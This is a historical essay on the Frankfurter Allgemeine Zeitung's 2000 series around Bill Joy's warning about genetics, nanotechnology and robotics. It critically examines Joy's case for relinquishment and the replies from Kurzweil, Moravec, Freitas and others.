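# The 2000 debate in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung over Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

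## How the Frankfurter Allgemeine came to print Joy's essay

On 6 June 2000 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a conservative German newspaper of record, printed a slightly shortened translation of an essay from the American technology magazine Wired. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end human existence, and proposed that scientists give up part of the research. The translation, "Warum die Zukunft uns nicht braucht", was part of a series in which Frank Schirrmacher, one of the paper's publishers, presented American scientists and engineers to German readers. Technologists in the United States and critics in Germany responded over the following months.

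The FAZ ran the series in its Feuilleton, which was odd because articles on computers or genes normally ran under technology, science or business. The Feuilleton is the culture section of a German newspaper, which reviews books, plays and concerts and is also where German intellectuals conduct their public quarrels. The best known of these, the historians' dispute over whether the Holocaust was historically unique, grew out of a speech by Ernst Nolte that the FAZ had printed on 6 June 1986, fourteen years to the day before Joy's essay. Hermes (2000), in *Avantgarde spielen*, a hostile account for the left-wing weekly Jungle World, observed that articles on computers and genes had for weeks been moving onto the culture pages, along with long interviews, a form the Feuilleton had hardly used before. For Joy's essay, Schirrmacher even wrote an introduction on the front page.

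Schirrmacher had the power to print the essay because he had sat since 1994 on the board of publishers, which sets the FAZ's editorial policy and has no editor-in-chief above it. He was 40 when the essay appeared. He had studied literature and philosophy in Heidelberg and Cambridge, joined the Feuilleton as an editor in 1985, and in 1989 succeeded Marcel Reich-Ranicki, Germany's most famous literary critic. Albrecht von Lucke (2014), in *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher*, an essay for the monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, credits him with bringing the internet, genetics and nanotechnology into the Feuilleton almost single-handedly, against colleagues who wanted to keep to theatre, music and literature. Eleven editors left the paper, in two waves, in disputes over his direction of the section. Von Lucke also thinks Schirrmacher wanted newspapers to start debates themselves,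 whereas earlier debates had come from the universities. Von Lucke was describing Schirrmacher's whole career, but the description fits the summer of 2000 well.

### The people and the terms

Joy dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, who forecast that computers would exceed human brain power within his readers' lifetime. Joy was also influenced by the forecasts of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither man's ideas were new in 2000. *Bill Joy on the threats of technology* (cisler, 2000), posted to the nettime mailing list two days after the essay went on sale, recommended it for Joy's credentials and remarked that others had said the same before. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay on 13 March, also emphasized Joy's standing as an industry pioneer who had broken ranks with a self-congratulatory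 business. Joy had also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of research in information technology. His credentials made him a very good choice for a German editor who wanted readers to take the subject seriously.

Three technical ideas recur throughout the participants' contributions. One is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects and machines atom by atom. Halfmann quotes Kurzweil's definition to this effect in *Schlecht geträumt*, a sociologist's commentary on the FAZ series, and adds that the technology's advocates expected molecular machines to build more molecular machines, much as machine tools make parts for other machine tools. In 2000 nobody had built such a device.

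Self-replication is the ability of an organism or machine, such as a bacterium, to make copies of itself that can then copy themselves. If every copy makes one more in each period, a single replicator becomes 2ⁿ after n periods, which is 1,024 after ten and more than a billion after thirty. The growth continues until the replicators run out of material or energy, or an enemy stops them, which is why a single escaped replicator worried people more than a single faulty machine.

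Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling takes T years, the number grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, so small differences in T matter a great deal. Over thirty years, doubling every two years multiplies the number by about 33,000, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about a million. Halfmann, summarising Joy, states the law as a doubling of computing speed every two years, and most participants used it in the same loose way, as a forecast of computing power. Component counts and speed rose together for decades, but they are different quantities, and neither measures intelligence.

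### The manifesto of 23 May

Schirrmacher announced the series two weeks before Joy's essay, in an article headlined "Die Nachschulung. Europa schläft" ("The retraining course. Europe is asleep"). In the English version, *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech*, Schirrmacher (2000) accused Europe's intellectuals of entering the new century in silence. He pictured one of them struggling with a new word-processing package, and thought this struggle explained the silence. He argued that Europeans had experienced the computer as a "retraining program", from typewriter to computer and from computer to internet, and so mistakenly regarded it as another appliance to get used to, like the car or the refrigerator. Kurzweil had predicted that the next twenty years would change life more than the whole twentieth century had. Schirrmacher wrote that the prediction might be wrong but was worth discussing, especially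 under a "green" government (the Greens had governed with the Social Democrats since 1998).

Schirrmacher's evidence about Europe is thin. He wrote that hardly anyone in Germany knew Kurzweil's name, perhaps because the German edition of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was titled "Homo S@piens"; that people noticed their dependence on data networks only when the "love bug", a computer virus, had stopped systems for a day; and that the public treated the decoding of the human genome by the American geneticist Craig Venter as a case for the patent office. He names no living European intellectual and quotes no European article. His complaint about patents also fits poorly with the FAZ's own coverage. Five weeks earlier, on 18 April, the paper had carried his report on a meeting with Venter, *Die Patente der Fliege* ("The patents of the fly") (Schirrmacher 2000), and an interview, *Dies ist ein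 Handelskrieg* ("This is a trade war") (Schirrmacher and Müller-Jung 2000), whose subtitle was about the abuse of patent law on genes.

Most of the article describes Americans. Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", told Schirrmacher that Europe had stopped thinking but had supplied the software, and that computers would one day ask the old questions of philosophy with the help of Kant and Heidegger. Daniel Hillis, a builder of supercomputers, was working on a mechanical clock meant to run for 10,000 years. On 19 May, in the lobby of the Waldorf-Astoria in New York, Schirrmacher watched Nathan Myhrvold, the billionaire who had run research strategy at Microsoft, give the young programmer Ben Goertzel fifteen minutes to explain the artificial intelligence he was building for the internet. Schirrmacher compared this scene to Sartre's arguments with Camus, which people had once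 travelled to Paris to see. The comparison is a large part of his argument that the conversations that used to make up intellectual life had moved, and that a culture section ought to follow them.

Some of the arithmetic is wrong, at least in the English text. Myhrvold said that computers had become a million times more powerful since 1970, which is twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months. Schirrmacher concluded that in 2010 a computer would need thirty seconds for a task that would have taken a 1970s machine a million years. That would require another millionfold increase, which would take another thirty years at the same pace. At Myhrvold's rate, the task would still take between three and four days in 2010. The text later gives the number of ways to arrange 59 objects as 10²⁰, described as roughly the number of protons and neutrons in the universe. The correct figure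 is about 10⁸⁰, which does match the usual estimate for the universe. Neither mistake weakens the plea that Europeans should pay attention, but nearly every forecast in the series relied on exponential growth, and Schirrmacher, who was introducing these forecasts to Germany, was not comfortable with the concept.

The manifesto does not mention Joy, although his essay had been on sale for ten weeks, and it conveys little sense of danger apart from Lanier's aside that "maybe we'll all go mad over here". Schirrmacher closed by promising articles over the next few months from the thinkers of the "third culture", so that Europe would help "write the code for tomorrow". Two weeks later he gave his most prominent space to Joy, an engineer who wanted some new technologies left undeveloped. These choices are consistent only if Schirrmacher wanted to attract attention more than to advocate a position.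 An insider's alarm showed that the subject was momentous at least as well as an insider's promises did, and Hermes thought that Schirrmacher played Cassandra in his introduction to Joy but was in fact fascinated.

### Edge and the American replies

John Brockman, a New York literary agent, used the phrase "third culture" for scientists and technologists who write on big questions directly for the public, without literary intellectuals as go-betweens. They met on Edge, his website and mailing list. On 10 July Edge sent out the manifesto in English, with an introduction in which Brockman said that Schirrmacher had already brought Joy, Kurzweil, Venter, the DNA pioneer James Watson, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the biologist Patrick Bateson to the forefront of German discussion. Brockman was praising a campaign for his own idea, so he may have overstated its success. Hermes, who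 wanted the whole thing to end, complained that the paper had given readers the same two names for weeks, "Kurzweil and Joy, Joy and Kurzweil". The FAZ and Edge had also begun to work together, starting with "The Second Coming", a manifesto by the computer scientist David Gelernter that they published simultaneously in German and English.

Seven people replied in the July mailing, and Edge's page for Schirrmacher's manifesto lists eleven. The sharpest objection came from Sebastian Schnitzenbaumer, the head of a Munich software company. He found the article interesting but biased, because it left out the "new economic spirit in Germany" and the people driving it. He blamed the generation of 1968, who had fought power in their youth and now held it, and who he said made poor managers and blind bureaucrats. His own generation, he said, worked around them. His company had just signed a contract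 to put all of Bavaria's government forms online, two years after he and some friends had started work. One contract, from his own company, is limited evidence. It also addresses a slightly different charge, since Schirrmacher had written about intellectuals, and a country can have lively software firms and a culture section that ignores them. If anything, Schnitzenbaumer's example supports the complaint that German newspapers had overlooked developments in their own country.

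Kai Krause, a German-born designer of graphics software who had spent much of his life in California, more directly disputed the claim that Europe had stopped thinking. He wrote that Germany had plenty of inventive people, but their work did not reach Americans because neither the language nor the context translated, and Americans took this for silence. He also doubted that Americans in general were doing the thinking, given the gap between someone like Hillis and the customers at a random petrol station. Stewart Brand, founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, called Schirrmacher's selection "an endearingly almost random sample of ideas and thinkers". He thought Germany more alert than most countries because it had translated his book on the 10,000-year clock and two German video teams were filming the clock's development. The historian of technology George Dyson pointed out that in 1679 Leibniz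 had described a binary calculating machine that used marbles falling through gates.

The American internet publisher Jason Calacanis agreed that the United States was leading the discussion and thought European founders were too ready to copy American companies, including their bad ideas. None of the seven discussed the dangers Joy had written about. The psychologist David Myers came closest by asking whether the internet makes people lonely.

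### The series and the book

| Date | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2000 | Schirrmacher's report on Venter, and the interview with him, in the FAZ |
| 23 May | Schirrmacher's manifesto |
| 6 June | Joy's essay, with Schirrmacher's introduction on the front page |
| 23 May to 10 July | Kurzweil, Watson, Ramachandran, Bateson and Gelernter introduced to FAZ readers |
| 27 June | Six pages of human genome sequence |
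| 10 July | The manifesto in English, with replies, on Edge |
| 31 August | Schirrmacher's follow-up article on Edge |
| 2001 | The anthology *Die Darwin AG* |

The genome pages were the most theatrical item. Venter's company, Celera Genomics, was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project, and on 26 June President Clinton announced at the White House that the sequencing was provisionally complete. The FAZ told its readers that Venter had sent it data at three o'clock the previous morning containing the last sequence Celera had decoded. It printed the sequence across six pages in columns of six-letter groups of A, C, G and T, the letters for the four chemical bases of DNA. Readers could not make sense of it, and it was a tiny part of the genome's roughly three billion letters.

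These pages appeared on 27 June 2000, not on 27 July as Hermes states. The newspaper's own note refers to "yesterday morning", which fits the day after the White House announcement. Janich's *Metaphern in der Genomforschung*, a philosopher's critique of the language of genetics, takes all its newspaper quotations from the FAZ of 27 June, and a library catalogue places the geneticist Hans Lehrach's article *Wichtiger als die Mondlandung* ("More important than the moon landing") in the same issue. Hermes also wrongly describes Kurzweil as an employee of Sun Microsystems, so an error in the month is not surprising.

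Metaphor allowed the FAZ's literary section, the Feuilleton, to claim the genome as its subject. The paper liked to say that DNA has letters, words and a grammar, which would make it a kind of book. Janich objects that it makes sense to speak of decoding only where a person has first encoded something, and nobody encoded the genome. The talk of a last sequence was also premature. According to *Craig Venter*, a retrospective by the German broadcaster DW, the public project had decoded only 54 per cent of the genome by April 2000 and did not publish its peer-reviewed results until February 2001.

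Debate over Joy's warning continued through the summer. Schirrmacher's *Beyond 2001* (2000), written from Dallas, begins with a visitor who assures himself that Joy's worries are mere science fiction and is pleased to have found a reply by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas.

The following year Schirrmacher collected the series in a paperback, *Die Darwin AG* (2001), published by Kiepenheuer & Witsch in Cologne. The title means roughly "Darwin Inc." (an AG is a joint-stock company), and the subtitle refers to how nanotechnology, biotechnology and computers "dream the new human being". The manifesto is on pages 22 to 27, and von Lucke's notes refer to other articles by Schirrmacher in the volume. Halfmann treats Joy and Kurzweil as the book's main opponents. He also discusses Rodney Brooks, the director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,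 whose forecast that people will gradually turn into machines is apparently on page 126.

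## Joy's argument for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy's essay is about 20,000 words long, and a good part of it is memoir: ham radio, *Star Trek*, nights of programming at Berkeley. He never sets out his argument as a list, but it comes to this:

1. By about 2030 computers will be powerful enough to make intelligent robots possible.
2. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviates to GNR, can replicate themselves, so a single mistake or attack can multiply.
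3. Using them takes knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could do it.
4. Defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat.
5. The only realistic course is therefore relinquishment, which means giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and the search for some of the knowledge behind them.

### Computing power and the two ways to lose out

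Until 1999 Joy expected Moore's law to end around 2010, when chip makers would reach physical limits. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as transistors, had become practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 industry could mass-produce machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". This assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months, the same rate as in Myhrvold's figure. If it doubled every two years, the rate Halfmann attributes to Joy, the same machines would arrive in 2040, but a ten-year delay makes little difference to Joy's warning.

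The step from a powerful computer to an intelligent one is much larger, and here Joy relies on Kurzweil and Moravec, though his own experience counted against their predictions. He had spent twenty years trying and failing to make computers reliable, and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He treats this record as a reason for fear, since people who cannot write dependable programs should not expect a robot species to turn out as planned. He does not consider that it is also a reason to expect the robots to arrive late.

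In the hotel bar where Joy met Kurzweil, the philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy does not answer the objection, and his argument does not need him to, because neither of the two ways he describes in which people might lose their place requires a conscious machine.

In Kurzweil's book, Joy found a passage about people gradually becoming dependent on machines. He learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. The FAZ and Edge later published a manifesto by Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning". Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People then leave more and more decisions to machines because the results are better, without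 deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for anyone to follow, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If humans stay in control instead, Kaczynski argues, a tiny elite would own the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. The elite might kill everyone else, let them die out through falling birth rates, or look after them like domestic animals.

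Moravec compares competition between robots and people to competition between species. When the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expects superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, where robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He adds that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Joy quotes this reservation and still calls the passage "a textbook dystopia". But the reservation weakens the comparison considerably, because the marsupials had no comparable protection.

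Taxes would do little to prevent dependence on machines, which grows while they work well and everyone is satisfied with them. Neither scenario requires a runaway replicator or a lone fanatic, since large companies and contented customers could bring about both. Joy's second and third premises therefore introduce a separate danger, sudden catastrophe by accident or attack, on which most of his case for relinquishment depends.

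### Replication in the hands of a few

Joy knew about runaway replication from 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it takes down a machine or a network. In the physical world, he wrote, "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

A short calculation shows why this alarmed him. Suppose a device with the mass of a bacterium, 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, copies itself once an hour, and every copy does the same. After 50 hours there are about 10¹⁵ devices, weighing about a kilogram in total. After 100 hours there are about 10³⁰, weighing 10¹⁵ kilograms, which is about the dry mass of all life on Earth. Ten hours earlier they weigh only a thousandth as much, so anyone who waits for conspicuous damage has less than a day to respond. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At one doubling a month, the same growth takes more than eight years. The calculation also ignores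 every limit on growth, and Freitas's reply to Joy is largely about such limits.

The extreme case is "gray goo", masses of uncontrolled replicators. Joy takes the term from Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularised molecular nanotechnology. Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Such replicators would require molecular machines called assemblers. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, though none had been built by the end of 2020, and that a simple laboratory accident could then produce gray goo. He cited a peptide of 32 amino acids that catalyses its own formation as a sign that replication might be more common in nature, and harder to control, than people supposed. John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley,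 thought Joy's reasoning moved too fast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million" and gave the jump from a self-copying peptide to a robot species as one example.

Joy based his third premise on a contrast with twentieth-century weapons. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. With GNR, he wrote, "knowledge alone" would be enough, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His model was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist who has lost his family takes revenge with an engineered disease. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

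One of Joy's own sources complicates his premise. *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, a talk by the biologist Matthew Meselson (1999), rejects the view that such weapons are easy to develop. By the end of the Second World War the American programme at Fort Detrick had some 250 buildings and about 3,400 employees. No wave of imitators had followed the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attacks in Japan in 1994 and 1995. Yet Meselson agreed that biotechnology could put mass destruction into "a multitude of hands". Joy's premise is therefore best read as a forecast, and a reasonable one for genetics. Unlike Joy, Meselson thought the outcome would depend less on lone misanthropes than on the policies of the leading states.

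### Why Joy ruled out defence

Joy rejects two alternatives before turning to relinquishment. One is to leave Earth for other star systems. He asks who would be responsible for the people left behind, and suspects that the emigrants would take the problem with them. The other is to build shields. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had rejected President Reagan's planned missile defence, calling a national umbrella against missiles nonsense. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system to defend the biosphere against dangerous replicators. Joy objects that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

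That is a good objection to Drexler's shield. Joy then extends it to robotics and genetic engineering in two sentences, with no example from either field, and this is the least supported part of the essay. The usual defences against an epidemic are vaccines and public health services, which hardly seem as dangerous as a plague. The precedent for relinquishment that Joy most admired was the United States giving up biological weapons. In *Joy, to the World*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, Virginia Postrel pointed out that the country had done so without closing its Centers for Disease Control or ending inoculations for its soldiers.

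### What relinquishment means

In Joy's English, relinquishment means "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The FAZ's German version is a little harsher. It reads "Die einzig realistische Perspektive, die ich sehe, lautet Verzicht" ("the only realistic prospect I see is renunciation"). In the next sentence, Joy's "limit" becomes a demand that we forgo developing such technologies, and the restriction on knowledge becomes a second demand rather than the means of meeting the first. *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens* (Brödner, 2001) quotes this passage but calls the demand a "Moratorium". A moratorium is a pause that normally ends on a set date or once a condition is met, and Joy names neither.

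Joy does not say exactly what people should give up. He thinks golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its developers take proper care, and he plans to keep making software more reliable unless he comes to believe that this makes the world less safe. He writes that if humanity could agree on what it wanted, it might understand what it should give up. Postrel replied that six billion people with their own plans would never agree on what they wanted.

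Joy's call to stop research made the essay news in the United States, where *Good Morning America* and CNN interviewed him. In July, Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, was still noting the "buzz". Myhrvold told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightened them. Postrel found Joy's remedy "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". Brown and Duguid disagreed with Joy more politely and thanked him for saying that there could be trouble ahead.

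### The bomb and the germ weapons

Joy uses the atomic bomb as an example of a project that continued after its original reason was gone. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos had worked on it because they feared a German bomb. When Germany surrendered, some of them wondered whether to stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy finds this reason strange and suspects that the work continued out of momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. The physicists went ahead with the test although Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A revised calculation put that risk at three in a million. In 1946 the United States proposed a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy, but it failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955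 both powers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concludes that scientists must decide early whether to pursue a dangerous technology. He complains that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began about fifteen years too late.

It is less clear what the physicists should have done instead. Joy had compared his warning to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, and Postrel observed that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb. Physicists who stopped work in 1939 could not have counted on Hitler's physicists to do the same. Joy answers that this time there is no war and no implacable enemy, only habit, desire and economic competition. But he also says that an arms race over GNR is perhaps the greatest risk, and in an arms race nobody wants to be the first to stop.

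Joy's hopeful example is the American renunciation of biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without asking anything in return. Meselson explains that the United States was pioneering weapons that were hard to invent but fairly easy to copy, and that it already had other means of mass destruction. Continuing would have given poorer states a cheap way to threaten it. This reasoning partly applies to GNR, because a leader who declines to invent something leaves less for others to copy. But Joy was asking companies and patients to give up profits and cures, whereas Meselson says the weapons Nixon renounced brought "no compensating benefit".

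Joy also leaves out what Meselson says happened next. Soviet officials believed the American renunciation was a hoax, and the Soviet Union continued its programme after joining the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to produce anthrax bombs, and in 1979 an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk killed nearly 70 people. The American decision may still have been right, since its benefits did not all depend on Soviet honesty, but it is poor evidence that relinquishment can bind a rival.

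### Could anyone verify it?

Joy accepts that promises need checking, and he asks for "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". Inspections would take place at physical sites and in cyberspace, and companies would need new protection for the trade secrets they had to reveal. He wants scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He also supports a call by Hans Bethe, who worked on the atomic bomb project, for scientists to stop all work on weapons of mass destruction.

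The biological weapons treaty had no verification regime to copy. In the talk Joy cites, Meselson says that it had no organisation, budget or inspections. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993, which had about 200 inspectors, would have been the better model. In 2000, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a protocol to add verification to the biological treaty. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, the head of the American delegation pronounced the protocol "dead" in November 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists verification among the subjects still under negotiation before a review conference in 2027.

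Joy's third premise, that GNR weapons will need neither rare materials nor large sites, makes his own proposal harder to enforce. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons partly because these needed rare materials and because tests left measurable radioactivity. The less GNR weapons depend on rare materials and large sites, the less inspectors can find, and Postrel concluded that Joy's regime would mean constant surveillance of every garage and basement on the planet. Joy could reply that relinquishment is supposed to come earlier. If the leading laboratories never produce the dangerous knowledge, nobody in a garage can use it, and there are far fewer leading laboratories than garages. This is the best reading of his proposal, and it explains why he wants to limit knowledge as well as products. But it requires someone to recognise dangerous knowledge before anyone has it, and to restrain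 companies that have strong reasons to continue. Joy himself told Markoff that he doubted whether commercial development could be restrained.

### One remedy for three technologies

Joy's premises do not apply equally to the three fields he groups together.

| | Genetic engineering | Molecular nanotechnology | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in 2000 | In use, with about 50 crops approved in the United States | Designs and simulations | Machines with little ability to learn |
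| Joy's main fear | An engineered plague | Replicators that destroy the biosphere | A superior species that displaces people |
| Self-replication | Organisms already do it | Would need an assembler | Would need robots that build robots |
| Most likely source | A small group, an army or an accident | An accident, an army or terrorists | Industry |

Joy's argument about small groups is strongest for genetics, because organisms already replicate and the tools were already spreading. That spread also made it too late to relinquish the whole field, so a ban could only have covered particular organisms or experiments. In nanotechnology there was still time to choose a safer design. Postrel asked whether engineers could make replicators depend on an outside source of energy, so that an escaped one would stop. The argument hardly applies to robotics. If the danger is that people become dependent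 or too poor to compete, much depends on who owns the machines and who makes the decisions, which a ban on knowledge would address only indirectly.

Brown and Duguid also took the three fields one at a time, and trusted society to restrain each. Their evidence was best for genetics, where within a year Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting modified food. For robots, they relied on computers lacking the language and common sense of a five-year-old, which was true in 2000 but is a poor guide now. The social forces they described also work mainly on companies that need customers and permits, and would not restrain someone like the vengeful biologist in Herbert's novel.

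## Replies from Kurzweil, Moravec, Freitas and Yudkowsky

Joy had taken his forecasts from Kurzweil and Moravec, and both men stood by them in their replies. They agreed that the technologies were coming and could do enormous harm, but Kurzweil objected to Joy's proposed remedy. Moravec doubted that anyone could stop the robots and was unsure whether anyone should want to.

### Kurzweil on the price of stopping

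Kurzweil (2001) answered Joy in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT. Dertouzos also rejected relinquishment, because he thought people were too bad at predicting technology to know what to give up. He doubted that faster chips would lead to self-replication. Kurzweil found this shortsighted, pointing out that software viruses copy themselves and do damage without being very intelligent. He expected engineered biological viruses soon and self-replicating nanotechnology in the 2020s, and he worried about a time when every college biotechnology laboratory could make a pathogen. He thus conceded most of what Joy had said about replication and small groups.

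Kurzweil refused to give up "broad areas of technology". Two centuries ago, he wrote, 99 per cent of people led short lives full of disease and poverty, and few people in 2001 would want to go back. People then, he added, would have thought it mad to live beside enough nuclear explosives to kill every mammal, yet their descendants had done so and prospered. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because it includes only risks that humanity has survived.

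He also thought nanotechnology could not be stopped as a single project, because it was the end point of a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry. He argued that a country that abandoned it would commit "economic suicide", and that if governments banned the research it would continue underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with all the expertise. These claims are in tension, because if nanotechnology needs the combined progress of a whole industry, a hidden group cut off from that industry will not get far. The warning about secret research is more plausible for genetics, where a small laboratory can do a great deal, and for research by governments, as the Soviet germ weapons programme had shown.

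Kurzweil wanted professional guidelines, regulators, defences designed for each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance. Postrel had complained that Joy's inspections would mean watching every garage, but Kurzweil's alternative also requires a good deal of surveillance, which he admitted would be hard to reconcile with privacy. Dertouzos accepted these measures as partial remedies. He was calmer about misuse because he thought the ratio of good to evil uses followed the ratio of good to evil people, which "stays pretty constant". But Joy's claim was that each evil person would be able to kill more people, not that there would be more evil people.

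### Computer viruses as a model for defence

Kurzweil's position depends on defences keeping up with threats, which Joy had denied. Halfmann reports that Kurzweil argued in the FAZ series that computer viruses had destroyed data but had also strengthened the "immune defence" of computer networks. He thought humanity could cope in the same way with nanotechnology, though it was far more dangerous.

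Moravec used a similar comparison in a talk at Stanford in April 2000, on a panel that included Joy and Kurzweil. The transcript, organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, does not name the speaker, but he describes Moravec's robots and comparisons with animal brains as his own. He said that anyone can learn to make dynamite or a fertiliser bomb, and that societies have developed ways of keeping such attacks rare. An engineered disease, he said, might do "considerable damage" before the world mobilised a thousand times as many people against it as had created it.

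Software defences work because defenders can recover from the first infections. After a virus infects some computers, an engineer studies a sample, and the antivirus company sends every customer an update within hours or days. Owners then wipe the infected machines and restore their files from a backup. Defenders cannot respond to an epidemic as quickly. In January 2020 researchers designed a vaccine against the new coronavirus within days of seeing its genetic sequence, but regulators authorised the first vaccines only towards the end of the year, when well over a million people had died. The world did mobilise, as Moravec expected, but it was late by Joy's standard.

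Antivirus software also lets some attacks through, which matters little when each does limited damage. If a defence stops each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it stops all of n attempts with probability pⁿ. A defence that works 999 times in 1,000 therefore has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts. That is excellent for e-mail but very poor against anything that could destroy the biosphere. Mistakes by the defence itself are also more serious outside computers. An antivirus program that deletes a healthy file causes a few hours' trouble, whereas Joy worried that Drexler's nanotechnological shield might attack living things.

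The analogy shows that defenders learn from attacks and that attacks attract funding for defence, but it gives no reason to think defenders will learn enough before the first catastrophic attack, which was Joy's point.

### Freitas and the heat of runaway replicators

Robert Freitas tried to calculate how much warning there would be if self-replicating machines began to consume the biosphere, the disaster Joy called gray goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) he coined the word "ecophagy" for it. The most useful limit he describes is heat. A machine that takes living matter apart and rebuilds it as copies of itself must break and form chemical bonds, and Freitas assumes that this releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram.

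This figure rules out replicators that double every hour until they have consumed the biosphere's 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry matter. They would release 10²³ joules in all, half of that in the last hour. During that hour they would give off about 80 times as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, so they would burn up long before they finished.

Replicators could escape notice only by working far more slowly, because faster ones would run hotter. Freitas took a warming of about 4°C as roughly the threshold for immediate detection, and calculated that replicators staying within it would need about 20 months to consume everything. Spread evenly over 20 months, 10²³ joules is about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or roughly 1 per cent of incoming sunlight and some 150 times the power humanity was using in 2000.

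The time replicators would need to consume the biosphere depends directly on the energy released per kilogram. If a better design released only 10 megajoules per kilogram, they could finish in two months with the same warming. Even over 20 months, they would consume 5 per cent of the biosphere every month at a steady rate, so a rise in the global average temperature would be too slow a warning. Freitas wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for infrared hot spots instead. He also recommended research on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage freely in the environment, though computer simulations of them could continue.

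That moratorium is relinquishment applied to one kind of machine. Kurzweil refused to give up broad areas of technology, but his position also allows a ban this narrow. On nanotechnology, then, the optimists and Joy disagreed mainly about how much to ban.

Freitas also answers half of Joy's case against defence, because a defence need not come too late if the replicators are detected early. But stopping them would presumably take other machines on the same scale, and Joy's objection to Drexler's shield applies to those too. Freitas's argument does not cover engineered diseases, since a virus can kill people without heating the planet.

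### Schirrmacher's visit to Dallas

Schirrmacher visited Freitas at Zyvex, a company near Dallas that called itself the first private developer of molecular nanotechnology in the United States. In the resulting article, dated 1 August 2000, he reported that the ecophagy paper contained 30 pages of complicated calculations and had already gone to the officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology programme. He recognised that the calculations did not address whether such robots were possible. Zyvex had none and was working on tweezers half a millimetre long that could open and close a thousand times a second. Freitas said the company could move single atoms but not yet place them precisely. Schirrmacher described the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, as one of Freitas's patrons. A year later Smalley argued in Scientific American that assemblers could never work, because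 their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one.

Schirrmacher left the technology to better-informed colleagues and wrote about imagination. Freitas said he had been "a dyed-in-the-wool Trekkie", and Joy had written in his essay about watching *Star Trek* while his parents were out bowling. Microsoft's head of research kept souvenirs of the series in his office, and Venter felt an affinity with Jules Verne's Captain Nemo. Schirrmacher concluded that science fiction had inspired these people as Homer had inspired the German Heinrich Schliemann to look for Troy, and that they now had the education and money to look for the utopias of their childhood. He thought fear of death drove them too. Zyvex's backer, a software entrepreneur who had just turned 50, was growing impatient, and nearly everyone in the laboratory liked the idea of being frozen after death.

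German intellectuals had laughed at Joy's *Star Trek* passage, and Schirrmacher thought they had failed to recognize their own subject in it. Critics who had worried for decades about Hollywood's effect on children now had the results in front of them, he argued, and Germans in particular ought to know how much power such models can have over reality.

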